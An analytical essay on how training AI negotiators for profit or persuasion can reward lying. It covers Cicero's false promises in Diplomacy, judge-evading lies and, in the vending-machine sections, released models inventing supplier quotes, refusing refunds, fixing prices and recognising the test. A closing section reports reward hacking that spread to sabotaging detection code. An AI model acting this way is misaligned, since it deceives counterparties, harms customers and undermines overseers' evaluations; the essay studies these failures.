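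The best evidence about people comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion, then had the chatbot generate at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to change it most. They did not use reinforcement learning to change the chatbots' weights, but this method still selects for belief change, so the argument about sound and unsound means applies.

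Selecting replies this way increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 percentage points on average. For a small Llama model, the effect rose from about 6 points to 9. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference, which suggests that El and Zou's similar method is a weak way to make models persuasive. Even the larger effects are small compared with the 86-point shift in the Old Bailey game, though people come to a political discussion with their own opinions and knowledge.

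The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues trace much of the persuasion to the number of factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. Selecting replies for persuasion added about one claim per conversation for the open models. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts and evidence, but fewer than 10 under other instructions. A chatbot that has to keep adding claims may run out of accurate ones, and most people will not check 25 claims during a nine-minute conversation.

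## Honesty as a constraint on a negotiator trained to win

In the Old Bailey experiments, subtracting points for misaligned strategies improved honesty more than instructions did. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that their grocery traders became less honest despite a KL penalty, so keeping a policy close to its starting model is not enough to keep it honest. They argue that nobody should deploy such negotiators without careful reward design, honesty constraints from a third party or explicit training against deception, but they don't test these remedies.

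Besides changing the reward, a designer can have one part of the system learn to win and another write the messages, or choose partners that retaliate when the policy breaks a promise. The most thorough tests of both ideas come from the board game Diplomacy.

### Charging for lies

Suppose a lie raises the average reward by g, a judge detects it with probability p, and each detected lie costs k. Training then discourages lying when

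pk > g.

In the earlier haggling example, honest bargaining earned 0.5 of the surplus and lying earned 0.585, so g is 0.085. If the judge catches half of the lies, any penalty above 0.17 is enough. If it catches one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 0.85, which is more than most deals earn.

Judges also wrongly flag some honest rollouts. If that fraction is f, the condition becomes (p − f)k > g. With p at 0.5 and f at 0.2, the necessary penalty rises from 0.17 to 0.28. If the judge tends to flag honest sellers who ask high prices, as the judge in the grocery experiment may have done, the penalty trains the model to ask for less.

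The gain from lying may be modest in practice. In *PieArena* (2026), where language models negotiate with one another in realistic scenarios, a one-unit increase in the gap between two sides' lie rates was associated with 3.23 percentage points more of the surplus for the side that lied more. If lie rates run from 0 to 1, a judge that catches half of the lies could offset that gain with a penalty below 0.07. But this is a correlation, and these models' average lie may gain less than the lies that reinforcement learning would select.

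A more basic objection is that the judge's verdict is only a proxy for honesty, so the policy can avoid the penalty by telling lies that the judge misses. Suppose an invented quote from another shop gains 0.1, the judge catches it half the time, and the penalty is 0.3. On average, the quote loses 0.05 compared with honesty. A vaguer claim to have seen the product for less elsewhere might gain only 0.08, but if the judge catches it one time in five, its average net gain is 0.02. Training would then replace the invented quote with the vague claim, and the measured rate of lying would fall by more than the true rate. A penalty of 0.5 would deter both lies, but it would also punish honest negotiators more when the judge wrongly flags them.

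*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) studies agents whose raters saw only part of what they did. Training for task success drove the deception rate to nearly 100% in all three tasks, because agents could gain from actions the raters did not see. A redesigned evaluation brought the rate close to zero while preserving true task success. In a role-playing task, the resulting agent always admitted its errors, but the reward model gave it a low score for doing so, and a designer who relied on that score would have preferred the deceptive agents.

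In a simulated negotiation, the designer can show the judge every message and each side's true limit. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes two further safeguards, in a test where customer-service models have a business reason to deny customers what they are owed. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, which rules out simple ignorance as the reason for a later false claim. The judge must also quote the false claim, and software checks that the quote appears in the transcript.

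The same paper shows why counting lies can be misleading. Fine-tuning for honesty significantly reduced lying under the business incentive. Fine-tuning on examples graded for deception did not clearly change how often the model lied under that incentive, but it made lies more successful in control conversations without the incentive. A fixed penalty per lie would not account for that increase in success.

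Another option is to replace the judge with a teacher model trained to be honest. *When Agents Collude* (2026) fine-tunes small models on 10,000 examples of honesty, freezes them, and uses them to teach larger ones. This avoids relying on a single verdict for each conversation, but the teacher may give poor guidance in situations its examples don't cover.

### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

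A judge that looks for false sentences can miss a misleading impression built from true ones. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, therefore measure the listener's beliefs. They list the relevant facts, such as the features of a house for sale, and have a language model estimate what the listener believes about each one. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

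(final distance from the truth − initial distance from the truth) / number of messages,

where the distance is the sum of the errors over all the facts.

Suppose a house has a garden but no new kitchen, and a buyer initially gives each a probability of 0.5. The initial distance is 1. If the seller falsely claims a new kitchen and the buyer's belief in it rises to 0.95, the distance becomes 1.45. If the seller also truthfully mentions the garden and the buyer's belief in that rises to 0.95, the distance returns to 1. The measure is then zero, even though the buyer is wrong about the kitchen. A policy trained on this measure could offset one important lie with several minor truths.

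Belief misalignment still agreed well with human judgment. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deception, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the measure. The next-best measure, which tracks how much beliefs change in either direction, reached 0.74. With so few conversations, this small difference doesn't establish which measure is better.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade buyers to view a house. They used about 9,700 dialogue pairs for training and 2,400 for testing. They gave the reward at the end of each conversation, so it accounted for misleading impressions that built up over several turns. Values in both columns below range from 0 to 1.

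| Version of the model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Kahneman–Tversky Optimization for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Kahneman–Tversky Optimization for task reward and low deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO for low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's headline result, a 77.6% reduction in deception, is for the last row relative to the instruction-tuned model. Relative to the base model, which is the one the researchers trained, the reduction is 74%. The task reward also fell from 0.53 to 0.40, about a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues write that there was no significant sacrifice in task performance. With a test set of this size, chance is unlikely to explain the fall. Imitating filtered conversations cut misalignment to 0.25 while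 preserving the task reward, so it may be the better choice for a designer who needs both.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about negotiators trained to win than it seems. The PPO run appears to have rewarded only low deception, so honesty did not conflict with success. The two did conflict in the run that combined both goals, which ended with less deception than the run for task reward alone, without lowering the reward. But training for task reward alone had failed to raise that reward, so there was little pressure toward dishonesty.

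In haggling, this measure would also reward disclosure that honesty doesn't require. A buyer that tells the seller its true budget makes the seller's beliefs more accurate, so it scores better than a buyer that truthfully declines to say. A designer who wants a negotiator to keep secrets without lying could treat every score below zero as zero, which would penalize misleading the other side without rewarding disclosure.

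### Separating the plan from the words

Training a negotiator on outcomes reinforces inventing a price quote because the same model chooses the bid and writes the message, and a single score rewards both. If the reward shaped only the choice of moves, and a separate component put those moves into words, a good result would not reinforce a lie.

Meta's Cicero, a 2022 system for playing Diplomacy, was roughly a negotiator trained to win with honesty as a constraint. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, without binding promises, and then all move at once. Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league and averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents.

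Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain why they kept its moves close to human play. An agent that learns only from playing itself can settle on conventions that human allies don't share. Cicero therefore predicted other players' moves by assuming that each of them maximizes

expected value − λ × (KL divergence from human-like play).

A model trained on human games supplied the human-like play, taking into account both the board and the conversation so far. For its own move, Cicero chose the action a with the highest value of

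expected value of a + λ log τ(a),

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would play a after the same conversation. People who promise a move usually make it, so the second term favors keeping promises. But Cicero used a λ of only 0.003 here. Suppose people keep a certain promise 98% of the time. Breaking it then lowers the second term by 0.003 × ln(98/2), or about 0.012. If a win counts as 1, Cicero would break its word for a gain of little more than one percentage point.

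Cicero's messages came from a language model trained to imitate nearly 13 million messages from human games. The researchers labeled each training message with the moves it implied, which they called its intent. They produced the labels with a second model trained only on situations in which the players seemed truthful about their orders. During play, the planner passed the move Cicero currently intended to the language model, which wrote a message to match.

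Software then filtered the candidate messages. One filter removed those that made the intended moves less likely. It caught 65% of the messages it should have and discarded 24% of all messages in a test. Before filtering, experts had judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan. These figures suggest that about 3% of the messages it sent still contradicted the plan.

Another filter removed messages that would lower Cicero's expected value, such as a warning to a neighbor about a coming attack, so the expected outcome of the game again affected which messages Cicero sent. The filter did not write lies, but its criterion did not exclude false messages that helped Cicero.

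### Which of Cicero's broken promises were lies?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with. One of them, Mike Lewis, wrote that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind," according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) searched the game transcripts and concluded in *AI Deception* that Cicero was an expert liar.

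The dispute is partly about what counts as an honest commitment. For Park and colleagues, the player has to be sincere when making the commitment and has to keep it afterward. Cicero's designers tied each message to the plan Cicero had when it sent the message. The planner then recomputed the plan after every message Cicero sent or received, and only the weak λ term held it to earlier promises.

In the most serious case, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and afterward told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because Cicero planned to betray England before making the promise. The plan could have switched to defending England and back again between messages, but the forum post *we need to talk about cicero* considers this possibility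 and dismisses it as absurd. Without a record of Cicero's intended move at each message, the question can't be settled, but the promise was most likely false when sent.

Park and colleagues' claim that the betrayal was also premeditated is less certain. Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves, and a false promise could have passed through a filter that missed a third of such messages.

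Two other cases look more like changes of plan. In one, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In the other, Cicero was playing Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. Park and colleagues' account of these exchanges doesn't show that Cicero already intended the attacks when it made the agreements.

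Even "change of plan" may be too generous a description when a promise covers several turns. Cicero's planner chose its intended moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people supplied the moves for later turns. A lasting non-aggression pact could therefore sound sincere when the planner had not yet chosen moves for most of the period it covered, and most people would hesitate to call that an honest promise.

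In the remaining case, Cicero was down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied, "I am on the phone with my [girlfriend]." This was plainly false when sent. The system for tying messages to moves could not prevent it, because the sentence implied no move. The language model had learned from people, who make such excuses.

These falsehoods may not have helped Cicero much. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people and found that it won through strategy and was weak at deception and persuasion. They also found that it did as well as before when they removed some of its ability to communicate. These findings weaken Park and colleagues' suggestion that repeated deception helped Cicero win one of its games by a wide margin. They also weaken Cicero as evidence that an honest negotiator can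 win, since its victories depended little on negotiating.

A haggling system could use the same division of labor, with one component choosing bids and another explaining them. Claims about a budget would need a separate check because they describe a fact, not a planned move. Hiding the budget from the component that writes the messages would prevent leaks, but if that component imitates human buyers, it might still write that it can't go above 30 dollars, because buyers often make such claims.

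### Partners that punish

The other players in Diplomacy can also enforce honesty. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested this at DeepMind with agents that exchange formal contracts instead of sentences. Under one set of rules, two agents can agree not to attack each other in the next turn. Under another, they agree on every move both will make. Each agent simulates how the game might continue to find contracts that benefit both sides. When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not.

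The researchers then made the contracts non-binding and programmed some agents to break them. The more sophisticated type assumed its partner would keep the contract and chose its own best move on that basis. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defenses. One kind of agent refused all further contracts with a partner that had broken one. The other, a sanctioning agent, kept its own contracts but also tried to make the offender lose, choosing the move with the highest value of

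own chance of winning − offender's chance of winning.

A sanctioning agent will accept a lower chance of winning to punish a player that broke a contract. Suppose one move gives both players a 20% chance of winning, while another gives the agent 17% and the offender 10%. The agent chooses the second. Once most players were sanctioning agents, players that broke contracts whenever it seemed advantageous won less often than players that kept them.

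Only one kind of agent learned when to break its contracts. It kept them until the immediate gain from a breach was large enough and the others' power to retaliate was low enough. The researchers tuned both thresholds to win as often as possible against six sanctioning agents. The tuned agent honored 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts and won 1.0% to 1.7% more often than its opponents. With the non-attack contracts, its first breach came at turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns.

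The penalty condition explains the timing of betrayals. Every agent can see whether its partner kept a contract, so the probability of detection, p, is 1. The penalty, k, is what the offender loses to retaliation over the rest of the game, and it shrinks as the game nears its end or the other agents weaken. Sanctions therefore made betrayal rare, but agents could still gain from it in some positions.

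A learning agent may also stop punishing others, because punishing lowers its own reward. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to stable. Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment against greedy play, a method that trains this kind of reciprocity into a language model's weights instead of programming it.

### Repeated dealing, reputation and checkable claims

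The argument for misstatement applied to negotiations in which the two sides never meet again and nobody checks what they say. If they might meet again, or someone might check, the expected gain from misstatement also depends on what the other party does after discovering a lie.

In the haggling example, a lie gains the policy 0.085 today. Suppose the partner discovers half of all lies and would otherwise have made m more deals with the policy, each worth 0.5 to the policy. If the partner refuses to deal with a known liar, lying loses the policy 0.25m on average, which is more than today's gain even if only one future deal is expected. If the partner merely stops believing the policy, this deterrent disappears, because the policy keeps today's gain and can still earn 0.5 from each later deal, as an honest negotiator would. Disbelief hurts the policy only where honest messages are also worth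 something, as in the coin game Trust-and-Split.

The training reward has to include the sales that a lie loses later. If each sale is scored separately, the model still gets full reward for a lie that wins one sale and ruins the next ten. A reward for a whole series of sales would count those losses, but if the length of the series is known, a lie in the last sale has no later sales to ruin. The final turns in Diplomacy have the same problem.

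Language models may also be poor at enforcing honesty in others. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets in which the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as a mechanic often does. When the same agents dealt with each other repeatedly, fraud remained widespread because customers reacted mostly to prices and did not punish fraud enough. Letting customers privately track sellers' reputations had small positive effects. Neither side took advantage of rules that made the seller's service verifiable.

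Making claims checkable deters lying only if someone checks them and the liar is worse off when caught. In the customer-service test described earlier, customers could look up the company's policy, and wary customers did so more often than trusting ones. Wary customers detected 72% of the lies told by the 11 models that lied most, and 18% of the lies told to them succeeded. Trusting customers detected 32%, and 58% succeeded. Yet these models lied to each group in about 38% of cases. They had not been trained in this setting, so failed lies had never reduced their reward. A model trained with wary customers would gain less from lying.

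Online marketplaces have a harder problem, because they often can't check a seller's claims at all. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulate one in which language models write product listings. Under competitive pressure, between 63% and 80% of listings contained invented attributes even though the models had instructions to be honest. The platform sees only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. After each round, it lowers a seller's reputation by

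c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation between 0 and 1, and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, about 0.075 in their simulation, spares honest sellers who receive a few mistaken complaints. The term with λ, about 3.6, compensates for a weakness of reputation systems, which is that customers scrutinize trusted sellers less and so report fewer of their lies. For the same excess of complaints, a fully trusted seller loses 4.6 times as much reputation as one with none.

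A lower reputation means fewer sales, but the models did not reliably make that connection on their own. They corrected their listings when a short note, added only after their reputation had fallen, prompted them to reconsider what might have caused the loss. Stating the reputation rule in their instructions did not have the same effect. The experiment did not update the models' weights. Reinforcement learning over many rounds would make the note unnecessary, because fabrications that lost sales would lower the reward. It could also teach a seller to limit its fabrications just enough to keep complaints below the threshold, although Yang and colleagues report that their penalty is robust to this kind of gaming.

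## What the conduct of released models shows about their training

Researchers who train a negotiator themselves can compare it with its starting version, but outsiders usually have only the finished model. This makes it hard for them to tell whether a released model that lies and fixes prices in a simulated business was rewarded for doing so in training. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, comes close to concluding that Anthropic's Claude models were. Its post starts from a general rule that a model becomes inclined to misbehave if its training environment rewards misbehavior.

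### The premises

The inference from a model's false claims to its training works only if the model made those claims on purpose, since a model can misremember a price without being rewarded for it. Its training must also have included tasks in which such claims raised the score, and a model that never trained on such tasks must be unlikely to make them.

The strength of this inference depends heavily on that last premise. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model's training rewarded lying in business tasks, and that a model trained this way would lie in the simulation 90% of the time. If other models would lie there only 10% of the time, seeing a lie raises the observer's estimate to 79%. If they would lie 60% of the time, it rises only to 39%.

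The second figure might be high because the simulation's instructions encourage ruthlessness. Models may also be imitating the bluffing in human business writing, or treating the simulation as a game in which nobody gets hurt.

### A simulated year of selling drinks

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year, starting with $500. The model looks for suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, so it measures only the outcome. The test doesn't change the model's weights. In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the test, several models run machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but each is scored separately.

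Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended its solo runs with just over $8,000 on average. Inc. quotes an email in which the model told a supplier that other distributors were offering chips for $0.50 to $0.80 a unit, though it had no such offers. Claude World describes a second lie, in which the model claimed to order more than 500 units a month exclusively from one supplier and got 40% off. It had been buying from competitors. It also refused refunds, listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes at the end of the year, and organized a price cartel in the Arena.

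Opus 4.7 invented quotes too. In the Arena, it received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and cited only real prices to suppliers, and it still made more money there than Opus 4.7. Its only questionable conduct was joining price cartels.

The table adds later models. Balances are averages for solo runs, and the last column refers to the Arena.

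| Model | Final balance | Lies to suppliers | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None found | In some games |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | None found | Yes, but less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | In all six games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | No |
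| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | No |

The last three results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which also gives the clearest evidence that the lies are deliberate. The paper counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 sent a new supplier a list of prices that it said its previous distributor had charged, but every price was 78% to 80% of the real one. In another run, the model was paying $1.35 per soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had requested and been refused.

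Such cases satisfy the first premise. A model that confused two suppliers would not produce a list of prices that are all about a fifth too low.

### Did the lies pay?

Some of the lies seem to have worked. The competing supplier matched the invented one-dollar price, which was 26% below what Opus 5.5 had been paying. But that supplier might have agreed to the same price without the lie. Rerunning the negotiation many times from that point without the false claim would show how much the claim affected the price.

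Across models, however, the best results did not always go with known misconduct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs never caught lying, had the highest balance in the September results, $15,515. Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing in its five Arena games, and it finished behind both rivals, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Opus 5 was the least reliable partner in the Arena, and it gained no obvious advantage from this. *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that it broke 11 truces over six games, while OpenAI's model broke two and Moonshot AI's Kimi model broke one. It paid only $8.54 in refunds over the same games. The $11,182 balance that TechRepublic presents as the result of this competition is actually the model's solo average. TechFeed reports that in the Arena round of July 24, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6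 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

None of this refutes the second premise. Training reinforces a lie when it does better than honest bargaining by the same model, even if another developer's honest model would earn twice as much. The leaderboard compares different models on their total skill, including how well they keep the machine stocked.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned much less, and its honesty may explain only part of the difference. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists many ordinary failures. The model wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a worthless "membership." It often left the vending machine mostly empty. It did much better when set to reason less, perhaps because long reasoning filled its memory and forced it to summarize and forget.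 It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained, perhaps partly because it didn't lie when bargaining.

### What the instructions explain

The simulation's prompt calls for ruthlessness fairly directly. It instructs the model to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance and states that it will be "judged solely" on the result. The Arena's prompt also threatens to shut down underperforming agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a published set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's testing and safety.

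Such a prompt could lead a model to act dishonestly even if training had never rewarded it for lying in business. Training that made it better at following instructions literally would be enough. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic similarly linked the model's greater willingness to deceive other participants in one multi-agent test to an explicit instruction to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly.

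The Arena also did little to discourage misconduct. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the July games, describes a "management" address where the models could report one another. Management answered every report by saying that action might or might not follow, and it never intervened.

In one of these games, all the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15. It then charged $2.14, which cost it about 1.5% of its profit per bottle, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the price, Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty. A broken promise to a rival would not count as a lie to a supplier, so the earlier GPT models' cleaner record depends partly on which victims the table includes.

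Still, the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 paid its refunds and Opus 4.7, given the same prompt, paid none. Andon Labs could test the prompt's role by running the same models with a prompt that asks for profit within the law and without false statements. If the lies disappeared, the original prompt would have been necessary for them. If they continued, the models' habits would have overridden a direct instruction, as the trained prosecutors' habits did in the Old Bailey experiments.

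### Bluffing learned from people

Citing a rival's lower price is an old haggling tactic, so a model may have learned it from business correspondence and advice before any reinforcement learning. In the grocery experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the released models also misled their partners without any training in that game.

Those models had already been through their developers' own reinforcement learning, so their behavior can't isolate the effect of human text. Isolating it would require testing a base model, one trained only to predict text, in the same negotiations. Over a simulated year, a base model would probably lose track of the business long before it had a chance to lie, but it might be able to handle a single email exchange with a supplier.

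Imitation also explains similarities between models better than differences. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI presumably learned from much of the same public writing, so something else has to explain why Opus 4.7 invented quotes and GPT-5.5 did not. Training could have rewarded lying in Opus 4.7 or discouraged it in GPT-5.5.

### Treating the simulation as a game

When Claude Fable 5 was deciding whether to pay a refund, its reasoning included the excuse that "customers are part of the simulation anyway." If a model acts on the assumption that the other party isn't real, a false quote is closer to a bluff in poker than to fraud, and its conduct is weak evidence of how it would treat real suppliers.

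The model's belief that it was in a simulation explains other passages less well. In one run, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation," but later, still believing it was in a simulation, it considered proposing price-fixing to a competitor under the name of "market stabilization."

The belief can also make a model more careful. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it suspected the simulation might punish collusion. In other cases it reasoned that competitors were allowed to message each other, joined the cartel and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused to collude on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

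The newest result shows even more caution, and suggests that a model can be almost certain it is in a simulation and become timid rather than ruthless. In November 2026, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that Claude Fable 5.2 had recognized the test and recalled details from the paper describing it, including that each product has a reference price and a base level of sales. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, haggled weakly and ranked 12th.

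Real transactions would test this explanation better. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, making 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. People represented by a stronger model got better results but generally didn't notice the difference, and instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices. This is some evidence against the idea that a forceful prompt is enough to change how a model trades. But the trades were between colleagues and for modest sums, nobody told the agents that their survival depended on profit, and we can't tell from a price whether an agent bluffed to get it.

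Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is closer to the vending test because its models start real businesses and compete for profit. The early results are small. One business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. If these businesses find more customers, researchers could compare what the same model tells real and simulated buyers.

### Comparing models whose training is secret

When two models face the same prompt and the same kind of supplier, a consistent difference in their conduct shows that the simulation alone does not determine it. The difference comes from how their developers made them, but the comparison doesn't show which part of development was responsible. Between successive Claude models, Anthropic may change the size, the training text, the reinforcement learning tasks and the safety training all at once.

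Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 show how hard it is to infer a model's training from its conduct. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Anthropic might have trained the newer model specifically against collusion, or removed a task that had rewarded collusion. A general change in ruthlessness is less plausible, because only the collusion disappeared.

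OpenAI's models moved in the other direction. GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model that Andon Labs has seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. GPT-6 Astra, from the same generation, never lied. Sol costs about an eighth as much to run as Astra, so they are clearly different models, but their conduct doesn't show whether they were trained with different rewards.

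A model's honesty in the simulation is no safer a guide to its training. A model that never lies there may have trained on tasks that rewarded lying and then gone through safety training that suppressed it. The absence of lies may also be due to chance, since a model that lies in one run out of five has about a one-in-four chance of completing six runs without lying.

The most quoted comparison of cartel formation may also partly reflect chance. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, in business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally rather than in Vending-Bench. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. The emails provide some evidence of a real difference. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many messages to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of its messages that concerned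 coordination was more than twice as high. Fable 5 may have formed more cartels partly because it talked to its competitors more.

In the Arena, a model's conduct may also depend on its rivals. GPT-5.5 joined cartels in the games with Opus 4.7 but never accepted an invitation to one in the five games with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Its weights were presumably the same in both sets of games, so the difference must come from its rivals or from chance. The conduct of Opus 5.5 may likewise reflect its rivals, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol, neither of which colluded.

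A single rate from a competitive setting is even harder to interpret. An auction study presented at ICLR 2026 reported deception in 44% of competitive interactions. To attribute such a figure to training, researchers would need the rate for the same models at an earlier stage of training.

A pattern within a single model may be more informative. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. The company speculates that what the model refuses to do depends on how easily others could detect it, not on how much harm it does. Training with an imperfect judge would produce this pattern, because the judge would rarely penalize tactics it tends to miss. But people also condemn insurance fraud in writing more consistently than they condemn bluffing or following a competitor's prices, so a model that learned its limits from human writing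 would refuse much the same acts.

### What the developers disclose

System cards mostly describe how the finished model behaves and give few facts about its training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on data and training. Its alignment chapter has sections on deceiving users in coding tasks, unintended communication between agents, and "metagaming," which roughly means reasoning about how a test or training task is scored. No heading in that chapter mentions negotiation or running a business.

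Anthropic's statements about its models' honesty are also hard to compare with the vending results. Its announcement that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models is compatible with the Arena results, though TechFeed describes them as undermining that claim. A model can deceive rarely across a broad set of tests and often in one that rewards only profit. In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic acknowledges weak robustness against adversarial agents. This weakness is consistent with the money lost to fraudulent suppliers, but it is another result of training and doesn't show which tasks led to it.

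The developers could test the inference without publishing their training data. They keep copies of a model from different stages of training and could run the same supplier negotiations with each. If invented quotes became common only during reinforcement learning, human text alone would not explain them well. The developers could narrow the cause further by removing one group of tasks and repeating the training, though this would be very expensive at the scale of a released model.

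### Exploits that spread from one task to another

Even if such a test showed that reinforcement learning made a model dishonest in business, the training tasks might have had nothing to do with business. The strongest evidence for this is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), which followed a model as it learned to cheat on programming tasks.

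Researchers first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat, then applied reinforcement learning to coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to them. One trick was to end the test program early with a signal that everything had passed. The reward covered only the coding tasks, but when the model began to cheat regularly, its misconduct in unrelated evaluations also rose. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

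The experiment compares behavior before and after training, a comparison that is missing for released models. It also shows that misconduct can appear in settings other than the one where training rewarded it. A model that invents quotes while running a vending machine might have learned to do so in negotiations, or it might have learned from badly designed programming tests that cheating is acceptable when a score is at stake. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models also made more false claims in persuasion tasks outside their training, though in that case the tasks were more alike.

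The researchers chose tasks they knew to be exploitable and told the model about the exploits in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the same effect. They tested for behavior such as sabotage and cooperation with attackers, so extending the result to haggling with a supplier is an extrapolation.

Safety training can make the origins of a released model's conduct even harder to trace. In one experiment, a model given standard safety training based on chat conversations behaved well in chats but remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tested such a model mainly in conversations could honestly report low rates of deception, even if the model would cheat when running a business.

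The other result came from instructions that told the model cheating was acceptable in the programming tasks. The model cheated on those tasks as much as before, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%, even though the reward was the same. Two released models could therefore have earned reward for the same exploits and still treat their suppliers differently, because their training prompts had described those exploits differently.
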